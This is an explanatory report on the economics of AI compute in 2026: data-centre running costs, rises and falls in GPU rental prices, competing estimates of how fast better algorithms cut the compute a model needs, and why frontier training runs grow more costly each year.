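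Electricity makes up about 7% of the yearly cost of owning and running the data centre, so doubling its price would raise the total by only 7%. Epoch AI assumes that the equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average, that cooling and other losses add 14%, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents. On these assumptions, the data centre uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which cost about $590 million.

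The lifespan of the chips matters much more. Epoch AI calculates that the data centre costs about $13 billion a year if the chips last three years and about $7 billion if they last seven. With a 9% cost of capital, a three-year life raises the factor for servers from 0.24 to about 0.40, and their yearly cost from $6.2 billion to $10.3 billion.

A chip's useful life usually ends when better chips make it uneconomical to run, often well before it breaks. The table shows why a chip can stay economical for a long time. According to SemiAnalysis, 100 megawatts can power about 48,000 GB300 chips, so a gigawatt would power about 480,000. At that rate, electricity costs about 14 cents per chip-hour. Once the owner has paid for the chip, renting it out for almost any price above that is better than switching it off, unless a newer chip could make better use of the same space and power connection.

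The same count gives a rough hourly cost for an owned chip. Dividing $8.5 billion by 480,000 chips and the 8,760 hours in a year gives about $2. The figure is about $3.10 if the chips last three years and about $1.70 if they last seven. The real numbers would differ a little, because Epoch AI priced GB200 servers and the count is for GB300s. They would be higher if some chips stood idle.

Epoch AI's earlier version of the model, for a smaller data centre with H100 servers, gave a yearly cost of $10.8 million per megawatt, compared with $8.5 million now. The newer chips also do more work per megawatt, so the cost of computing fell by more than the cost per megawatt. But some of the drop comes from changes in the data centre's size and other assumptions.

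### Why rents rose in 2026

Most companies that rent AI chips sign a contract for months or years. They rent from hyperscalers or from neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave that specialise in AI chips. The customers on four- or five-year contracts are usually large AI developers, which may rent tens of thousands of chips at once. Smaller developers mostly sign for one to three years. Customers can also rent by the hour, on demand, if any chips are available.

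SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month about the price of a one-year H100 contract. It publishes the middle half of the answers, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters. It also runs a composite index, described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which combines these surveys with prices collected every hour from cloud companies and gives hyperscalers the most weight. All the prices in this table are for one H100 for one hour:

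| Period | One-year contract | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | |
| Early 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $5.78 |
| Early 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.60 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | |

The middle of the range of rents for one-year contracts fell from about $3.05 per GPU-hour in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. By March 2026 it had risen almost 40%, to $2.35. A training run of 400 million GPU-hours, like the $800 million example in the previous section, would have cost $680 million at the October rent and $940 million at the March rent.

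The composite index hardly moved during these months. SemiAnalysis says that advertised prices often lag behind contract prices. Companies that rent out chips on demand tend to keep the same price for a long time and run out of chips when demand rises. On-demand H100s were sold out from February. Contract prices are the better guide here, because the advertised price of a chip that nobody can get is weak evidence about the market.

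The increase surprised most of the industry, which before late 2025 had expected H100 rents to drop a lot as Blackwell chips arrived, since these do the same work more cheaply. Cottier and colleagues made a similar assumption when they estimated how fast chips lose value. In early 2026, however, some customers renewed H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years before.

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand. People had begun to use AI agents, which do long tasks in many steps and produce far more tokens than a chatbot. AI image and video tools also needed a lot of computing. Anthropic's annualised revenue, its current revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion within a quarter. AI developers had also raised new money and spent much of it on chips.

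Supply could not catch up quickly. Expensive memory and servers had delayed some new installations, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September 2026. The large developers also renewed the contracts on their older chips, so few of those chips returned to the market.

The shortage partly made itself worse, because customers who feared they would find no chips later held on to those they had or signed longer contracts. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) described a new index from Silicon Data that shows the on-demand rents the market expects in the future. The article reported that long contracts were not always cheaper than renting on demand, because some companies would pay extra to be sure of having chips.

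Rents kept rising until the autumn. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by late November the rent for a B200, a Blackwell chip, was 48% higher than in late August. The going rate for an H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory, was $6.53 an hour. The price of using AI models fell over the same year (Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*), so companies that rented chips to serve customers paid more and charged less.

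### Signs of a surplus in late 2026

In November, rents for many chips started to fall. SpaceX, which rents out many Nvidia chips, cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Parekh also reports that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX then offered them to new customers for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the going rate.

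The size of the fall depends on what one measures. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports SemiAnalysis's finding that contract prices for the B300 and GB300 dropped 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), from the Chinese news service Cailianshe, cites a report by the news outlet The Information that prices for multi-year contracts on some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell 30% to 40% within weeks. The Cailianshe article also gives smaller figures. The head of one AI company had just signed contracts of three to five years at 20% below October's average, and on-demand rents for the B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November.

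Large clusters of chips seem to be a separate market from small ones. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that on 28 November, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said rents were falling for groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer but rising for some tightly connected clusters. Musk is not a neutral source, because SpaceX earns money from high rents. But his claim makes technical sense, because many small groups of chips in different places cannot replace one large cluster for training a very large model.

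People disagree about whether the cause is more supply or less demand. SemiAnalysis, as 华尔街见闻 reports, denies that demand is weakening. For most of 2026, nearly all new chips went straight into five-year contracts, and so few were available for shorter periods that prices became distorted. That has begun to change:

- A programme run by Nvidia and several partners is adding more than 600 megawatts of computing, mostly for contracts of one to three years.
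- SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts and plans to offer computing on short contracts.
- About 300 megawatts that foreign customers had rented need new tenants because of new American export rules.

In June, the bank JPMorgan estimated that manufacturers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026.

Other reports suggest demand has cooled too. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply that casts doubt on the belief that demand for Nvidia's chips is endless. According to 财联社, higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres have made AI companies less eager to buy. In early December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some AI start-ups were quietly looking for others to take over servers they had rented.

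A few weeks of data can't show whether rents fell because supply grew or because demand weakened. The new supply is easy to identify and would lower rents even if demand stayed the same. The start-ups' unwanted servers are better evidence of weak demand than Anthropic's decision about its H200s, since a company may give up old chips because it has newer ones. Even after the fall, SpaceX was asking $5 an hour for an H200, about twice the hourly rate on a one-year H100 contract in March.

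### Which price matters to whom

For a company that buys its own chips, the cost depends mainly on the purchase price per unit of performance, the cost of capital and how many years the chips stay useful. A rise in rents after the purchase does not increase the company's costs. It may even help, because old chips stay useful for longer if they still earn a good rent. In Epoch AI's example, the difference between a useful life of three years and one of seven is worth about $6 billion a year.

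A company that rents chips pays the market price whenever it signs a contract. It benefits from better hardware only if the chips' owners pass on the savings, and they have little reason to during a shortage. In November 2026, SpaceX's reduced price was $10 to $12 an hour, five or six times the $2 an hour that an owned chip costs in the rough calculation above. Even if servers had doubled in price since Epoch AI built its model, an owned chip would cost only about $3.50 an hour.

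Buying chips is still difficult and risky for a small developer, which would have to raise the money, wait for delivery and find a building with enough power. It would also bear the loss if rental prices collapsed a year later. A renter with a short contract can leave or negotiate a lower price, but one that signed for five years at the peak bears much of the same risk as an owner.

Rents also matter to owners who could lease out their chips. If a chip costs its owner $2 an hour but would earn $10 from a customer, using it for an experiment means giving up $10. SpaceX leases chips to other companies, but Musk has also been looking for GB300s to rent for running its Grok models, so that SpaceX can use the unleased part of its own Colossus 2 data centre only for training.

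## How fast do better methods reduce the computing a model needs?

Better methods let developers reach a given capability with less computing every year. The best-known estimate is that the compute required falls by a factor of nearly three each year, but other estimates range from about 1.6 to 60. They differ mostly because researchers measure different things under the name "algorithmic progress".

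The usual measure compares an old method and a new one at equal capability:

**compute-equivalent gain = FLOP needed with the old method ÷ FLOP needed with the new method**

If the old method needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to reach a certain test score and the new one needs 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup>, the gain is 4. A better method reduces the FLOP required in the cost identity from the first section. A "method" includes the model's design and how developers train it. In most measurements it also includes the training data, which is why Epoch AI often uses the term "software progress" instead of "algorithmic progress".

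Gains compound from year to year, so the rate matters a great deal. The next table shows how long the required compute takes to halve at different rates, and what matching the $800 million training run priced earlier would cost two years later if chip prices stayed the same.

| Gain per year | Time for required compute to halve | Cost of matching the run after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 18 months | $310 million |
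| 3× | 7.6 months | $89 million |
| 10× | 3.6 months | $8 million |
| 60× | 2 months | $0.2 million |

### A trend across 231 language models

The estimate of nearly three a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They measured performance by loss, a number that shows how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. They began with a scaling law, a formula that gives a model's loss from its number of weights *N* and the number of tokens *D* in its training data:

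***L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*<sup>α</sup> + *B* ÷ *D*<sup>β</sup>**

*E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from data. Larger models and more data both reduce the loss, with diminishing returns.

This formula has no place for better methods, so Ho and colleagues added one. They replaced *N* and *D* with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the publication year *Y*, starting from a reference year *Y*<sub>0</sub>:

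***N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* × e<sup>*a*(*Y* − *Y*<sub>0</sub>)</sup> and *D*<sub>eff</sub> = *D* × e<sup>*b*(*Y* − *Y*<sub>0</sub>)</sup>**

With better methods, a newer model with a billion weights may perform like an older one with two billion. Training compute is about 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens, so gains in effective weights and effective data multiply. If effective weights double every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute doubles every 8 months (1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8).

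Ho and colleagues gathered results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They had enough information on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, each with a measured loss on text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose among them by how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit.

In the study's preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7× a year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3× to 1.8× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* bases its range of roughly 2× to 6× a year on this study. The true uncertainty is probably greater, since Epoch AI reports an interval of 1.5× to 64× a year with updated data.

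Extrapolating the trend across the years 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000×, though no comparison in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000×. Over the same years, the physical compute used in training runs grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to larger training runs and the rest to better methods.

Because methods and compute improved together, it is hard to tell statistically which reduced the loss. The formula also treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can make the estimate of progress too high or too low. For example, if the developers with the most data also have the best methods, the formula attributes gains from the methods to the data and underestimates progress.

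On the other hand, the measured rate of progress may well be too high. In experiments that keep the method fixed, extra data seems to reduce loss much more than it does in the fitted formula. Whitfill's first estimate is that the measured rate is about nine times too high, which would mean that required compute halves about every six years instead of every eight months. Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 study, has called this objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", though he still believes that required compute falls several-fold each year.

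### Testing the innovations by experiment

Experiments avoid the problem of unequal developers, because the researcher decides what changes between models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an alternative or older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. The components included the method for tracking word order, the formula inside each processing unit, and the rule for adjusting the weights.

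Most of these changes gave a gain of less than 2×, and the gains overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains imply that a modern model is 21.7 times as efficient as the kind used before 2017, but when the researchers combined all the changes, they measured only 7.9×. Published estimates for other innovations, including better data, raise the total to about 76×, far below 22,000×.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by examining whether an innovation helps more in larger training runs. Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of what it has read. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. It lets the model relate all the tokens in a passage directly to one another, and nearly all large language models now use it.

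The team trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best results of each:

**loss above the minimum = constant × *C*<sup>−*k*</sup>**

Here *C* is training compute and *k* measures how quickly loss falls as compute grows. The fitted *k* was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. To reach the same loss, the LSTM needs more compute than the transformer by a factor proportional to *C*<sup>0.093/0.067 − 1</sup>, or about *C*<sup>0.39</sup>, where *C* is the transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in *C* makes this factor about 2.4 times as large. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer at a fairly high loss and 29 times as much at a lower one.

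The balance between model size and data also matters more at large scale. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on few tokens or a smaller model on more. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule that put most additional compute into more weights. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on the Chinchilla model found that weights and data should grow about equally. With 100 times the compute, the first rule gives about 29 times the weights and 3.5 times the tokens, while the second gives about 10 times each.

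Extrapolating to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues arrive at these gains since 2012:

| Innovation | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| Moving from LSTMs to transformers | 352× |
| Balancing model size and data | 3.7× |
| The other innovations counted | 2.6× |
| All together | about 3,360× |

The total corresponds to 2.1× a year. The first two innovations account for 88% of it, measured in logarithms so that the shares add up. The other innovations help about equally at any scale, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that they add a gain of only about 9% a year.

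These totals are much less certain than the experiments behind them. The largest model had 29 million weights, about a hundredth as many as SmolLM3, and the final experiments took three days on eight older GPUs. The extrapolation spans several powers of ten in compute. If the gap between the two values of *k* were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485× to about 36,000×, even with the curves anchored to a measured result. The two scale-dependent innovations still account for most of the gain in these tests.

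The gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, may also grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant gain of 2×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found much larger gains, of 7× at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and 20× at 10<sup>20</sup>. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute.

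Scale dependence also means that a yearly rate tells readers little unless they know the baseline. If developers discovered nothing new and simply trained larger mixture-of-experts transformers each year, the models' efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary transformer, assuming a constant 2× gain over the latter.

### Why this favours large developers

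A small developer gains less than a large one from the same papers. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, the gain from all the innovations is only about 20× at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. That is less than the 32× from a decade of Moore's law, if hardware performance doubles every two years. At the 2023 level of compute, the gain is thousands-fold.

Large developers also have a better chance of finding the next such method. An idea that would be very valuable in a huge training run may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small one, so a laboratory that can afford only small tests might reject it. If compute stopped growing, developers might discover new methods more slowly, and the benefit from existing ones might also grow more slowly.

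In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) estimated the gains available at a small, fixed scale, using a public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun. Competitors try to train a model with about 124 million weights to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. The data and the size of the model stay almost the same, and the organisers record the details of every winning entry.

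The competition implies that the FLOP required fell by a factor of 1.6 a year from GPT-2 in 2019 to 2026, or about 30× in total. Nearly all the reduction in training time during the competition came from doing less arithmetic. Better use of the hardware contributed only about 1.1×, though Gundlach points out that the starting code was already highly optimised.

The speedrun may overstate a developer's gains elsewhere, since some of the tricks work only on this task or at this size. It implies a gain of 6.8× for 2019 to 2023, while the earlier experiments predict only 2.9×. Some of the difference may also come from useful innovations that the experiments left out. When Gundlach adds a rough allowance for better data and better use of it, the estimated yearly gain rises to about 2.2×.

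### Catching up with an existing model

None of these figures directly measures how soon a second developer can match an existing model. The second developer knows that the capability is possible, may know how the first developer achieved it, and can sometimes train on the first model's outputs, a practice called distillation.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures this kind of progress. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Its technical governance team took models from 2023 to 2025, with training compute estimated by Epoch AI and capability scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The calculation went as follows:

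1. Choose a capability score.
2. Find the first model in the data that reached it, and then every later model that reached it with less compute than any before.
3. Draw the best-fitting line through the compute of these models over time, on a logarithmic scale.
4. Repeat for other scores and combine the slopes.

An average of the slopes, weighted towards the scores the author thought had the best data, gives about 60× a year. The median slope gives 16×. Taking other research into account, the author's best guess for the following year was 20×, with an 80% chance that the true rate was between 2× and 200×.

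The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model scored higher with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But it also writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so it needs more compute each time someone uses it, which offsets some of the saving in training.

The method produces some absurd results when few models reach a given score. At one score, the line implies a gain of about 30,000× a year. In another example, from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million times, in a year. More likely, one company used its compute less efficiently than the other.

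One critic argued that inefficient models like this produced the main result, naming Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. When the MIRI author repeated the calculation without them, the average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew the objection but still considered the method unreliable, because reasonable changes in the data alter the result so much.

Other objections are harder to test. Developers may train newer models to do well on the benchmarks (standard tests) in the index, and test questions may leak into training data. Either would make progress look faster than it is. Reasoning models also use more computing when they run, which the calculation ignores. The author replied that this matters little for the most dangerous uses, since completing one task is usually cheap. It matters more for ordinary commercial work.

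The two sides ended up with similar estimates. The critic agreed that 3× was too low for catching up. The author predicted that the lowest training compute needed to reach one test score would fall by a factor of 20 in the year to September 2026, and the critic predicted a factor of about 13. The median of 16× summarizes the evidence better than 60×, because a few extreme slopes can greatly raise an average.

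Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, obtained a lower rate with a different method. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. They then assumed that this score depends on training compute *F* and on the quality of the methods *b*:

**capability = *k* × ln *F* + *b***

The constant *k* (not the *k* in the loss formula above) measures how much capability a developer gains by using more compute with the same methods. The researchers estimated it from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ mainly in size. Their estimates averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6, each year.

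The result depends heavily on *k*, which comes from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family gives 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20×. Including the uncertainty within each family widens the range to 1×–50×. The study also excludes models that the researchers identified as distilled, because those models' compute totals omit the compute of the larger model behind them. MIRI's author objects that real followers will use distillation whenever they can. Including distilled models helps predict what a follower will need, while excluding them gives a better idea of how fast methods improve.

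### How much comes from better data

Even a gain of 10× a year is hard to explain by better algorithms alone. At that rate, methods would have become about a million times as efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. As Anson Ho points out for Epoch AI, the two models' designs are too similar to make that plausible. He suggests that much of the gain came from better data, and some from innovations whose benefit grew as training runs became larger.

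Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from huge amounts of artificial mathematics problems, computer code and questions like those in the benchmarks. By 2025, two companies that prepare training data for AI laboratories each had revenue of about $1 billion. Millidge admits that his argument is based more on experience than on detailed evidence, and suggests training old and new model designs on old and new data to see where the gains come from.

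Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model, and one public dataset. They trained models using combinations of these recipes and datasets, with up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute required by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

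The newest recipe and data together cut the computing needed by 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total. Multiplying their separate gains would give 44×, so the gains overlap, as those from individual components did in the earlier experiments.

Choosing data carefully may matter less for larger models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped when training used little compute but hurt when it used enough. Patel and Han also argue that better training recipes are valuable mainly because they make very large training runs possible, which small experiments cannot measure.

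The choice of test also matters. Models trained on the Pile, a dataset in the experiment that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse on the ten benchmarks than models trained on an older collection of web pages. The order might be different on a test of programming or law. This is one reason Gundlach doubts that most progress in general comes from improvements in data, but finds it plausible for specialised benchmarks. He estimates that better data quality alone gave a gain of perhaps 2× to 4× since GPT-2. Using more text would also have helped, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same small collection many times over.

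Steven Byrnes, who has no experience training language models, reaches a similar view by sorting the improvements into types. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and its correct settings, amount to less than 10×, or about 30% a year. He had estimated 3× to 5× before he revised the account in February 2026 following comments.

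Byrnes treats other improvements separately. Some let a model handle longer texts, and he does not try to quantify these. Others fit the software to particular chips. These can save a lot of money, but the savings cannot keep multiplying indefinitely, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%. Better data and distillation form a third group. Other changes, such as training a model to follow instructions or to reason at length, give it new abilities that are hard to express as a ratio of FLOP.

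Byrnes believes that the figure of eight months mostly reflects developers getting more and more benefit from the one-time change to transformers. He also doubts an estimate of about 4× a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which he suspects counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then bring it back to 60%. If someone counts that recovery as a 1.5× gain in methods and also counts all the new chips as growth in compute, the same improvement appears in both totals.

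Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small model that the researcher Andrej Karpathy can train for $73. It matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train seven years earlier, so the cost fell by a factor of about 600. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed 6×, better learning algorithms 5×, software improvements 2.5× and better data 8×. These numbers multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit, so they show only that his account is possible.

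Progress also seems to vary between tasks, which a single yearly rate would hide. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used results from about 7,000 versions of models on six benchmarks to estimate the highest score that models typically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of the benchmarks, estimates from older models also described newer ones well, so the best score for a given amount of compute had hardly changed. In mathematics, it kept rising.

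*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that methods shared across the industry improved efficiency by 7.5× over the period it covers, while compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold. Differences between developers were much larger than the shared gain, and one developer could need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability. Better techniques had their largest effect below the frontier, where they let smaller, cheaper models do what larger ones had done before.

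### Which rate to use

The estimates disagree less than they seem to, once one looks at what each of them holds equal and what it counts as progress:

| Source | Gain per year | Performance held equal | What counts as progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57× | Score on ten easy benchmarks | Public recipes and data, at small scale |
| Gundlach | 1.6× | Loss, with model size also fixed | Training methods, with the same data |
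| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Loss | Model design and balance, as compute grows |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7× | Loss | All pre-training methods and data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | Combined score from 38 benchmarks | Methods and data, without distilled models |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | General capability | All of training, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16× (median) or 60× (average) | Average benchmark score | Everything, including distillation |

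Studies that use loss mostly find lower rates of progress than studies that use benchmarks. Loss measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and post-training does little to improve that. A benchmark score also reflects reasoning, artificial data and practice on similar questions. On some benchmarks, reasoning models brought as large an improvement as the transformer did, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

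About 1.6× a year is the most suitable figure for a small developer that adopts better training methods but keeps the same chips and data. A range of 2× to 3× a year is the best supported for pre-training across the industry, where runs get larger and data improves each year, although Whitfill's objection means even this could be too high.

A forecast of what the leading laboratories can do with a given amount of compute should also include post-training. Epoch AI's best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×, is reasonable. A narrower range would be hard to defend because so little information about post-training compute is public. One direct comparison supports the lower part of Epoch AI's range. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, which implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

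Evidence from 2023 to 2025 suggests that the compute a follower needs to match an existing model on benchmarks falls by a factor of roughly 10 to 20 each year. This rate applies only to capabilities that some developer has already reached. Distillation reduces the compute needed to copy a strong model, but it doesn't let the leading developer train a stronger one with the same compute. Extending the rate over many years would also be unwise, since nobody has observed such fast progress for long.

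Governments that regulate models by training compute need to know the catch-up rate. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year and warns that a fixed threshold will gradually miss dangerous models. At the lower rate, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years, which is still more than DeepSeek-V3 used. At the higher rate it would take about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup>, which a single H100 at 25% utilisation could do in about three weeks. Forethought is more hopeful about such limits. If most gains appear only in larger training runs, capping the size of those runs would also hold back much of the progress in methods, and the threshold would not have to fall as fast.

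## Why do the most advanced models cost more each year?

The most advanced models cost more each year because developers increase the computing power they use much faster than its price falls. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the AI chip performance a dollar buys grows only about 1.49-fold a year. Better methods also reduce the cost of reaching any given capability, but the leading developers use them to build more capable models instead of spending less.

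### How fast compute and cost have grown

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training costs are rising about 3.5 times a year. Dividing the growth in compute by the improvement in hardware gives almost the same answer:

**growth in cost = growth in compute ÷ growth in compute per dollar = 5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4**

Over three years at these rates, compute grows 125-fold and cost grows 38-fold. The last run costs about 70% less than it would have if hardware had not become cheaper.

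The division is approximate, because the compute figure covers the years since 2020 and the hardware figure only those since 2023. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) used an older hardware trend of 1.4 times a year and got cost growth of 3.57 times a year. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth in compute is 4 to 6 times a year, which implies that costs grow by 2.7 to 4 times a year.

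An earlier paper, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), found slower growth. It estimated that the cost of the final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Its data end in 2023 and include several years before large language models became the main expense. With GPT-4's $40 million in 2023 as the starting point, a frontier run in 2027 would cost $1.3 billion at the lower rate and $6 billion at the higher one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that the next generation of runs will cost $1 billion to $10 billion, a range that includes both figures.

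Developers have increased training compute by using more and better chips and by training for longer. According to Epoch AI, the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. A longer run gets more computing out of the same cluster, so the developer can buy fewer chips at the start, though it doesn't make each chip-hour cheaper.

Training runs will probably have to stop getting longer soon. A developer planning a run of more than about nine months would do better to start later with newer chips and methods, and on current trends frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. If compute is to keep growing fivefold a year after that, spending on clusters will have to grow about 3.4-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold.

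### Why each improvement takes so much more computing

Performance improves with compute, but with diminishing returns. The scaling law in the previous section describes this for loss. DeepMind researchers estimated its constants from more than 400 models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in that paper and found that the original constants fitted them badly, partly because DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected version is:

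***L* = 1.82 + 482 ÷ *N*<sup>0.348</sup> + 2,085 ÷ *D*<sup>0.366</sup>**

As before, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. No model can remove the first term. If a developer divides its compute *C* between weights and tokens in the best way, the rest of the loss shrinks in proportion to *C*<sup>−0.178</sup>. This exponent is the product of the exponents of *N* and *D* divided by their sum.

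The next table applies this formula, with the cost of computing from the $800 million example earlier.

| Training compute | Approximate cost | Removable loss left | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | $16,000 | 0.324 | |
| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | $160,000 | 0.215 | 0.109 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | $1.6 million | 0.143 | 0.072 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | $16 million | 0.095 | 0.048 |
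| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | $160 million | 0.063 | 0.032 |

Each tenfold increase in compute achieves about a third of the improvement still possible. The first increase costs an extra $144,000 and the last an extra $144 million, yet the last brings less than a third as much improvement as the first. The bottom rows of the table are extrapolations, since the largest models in the DeepMind study had about 16 billion weights.

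Halving the removable loss takes about 49 times the compute with the corrected constants. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives about 90 times, the figure the original constants imply.

Test scores show a similar pattern. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* uses results from 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Ten times the compute multiplied a model's odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. That would raise a score of 50% to 69%, but a score of 90% only to 95%.

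Small improvements can still be worth a lot, because the chance of a mistake grows with the length of a task. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of steps and any mistake ruins the work, it has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. If it makes mistakes in 0.5% of steps, it has the same chance of finishing a task of 138 steps. A developer may therefore pay dozens of times more to halve an error rate that already looks low.

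### Why developers don't keep the savings

Suppose a developer plans a $500 million training run and then finds a method that needs a third of the compute. It could train the same model for $167 million, or spend the full $500 million on a model that would have cost $1.5 billion with the old method.

When a new method makes models cheaper to develop, developers usually build a better model instead of saving the money, according to Amodei in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Amodei imagines that a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A method that is twice as efficient would halve all of these costs. But because a more capable model is worth so much more, developers spend the whole gain on capability and often increase their budgets as well.

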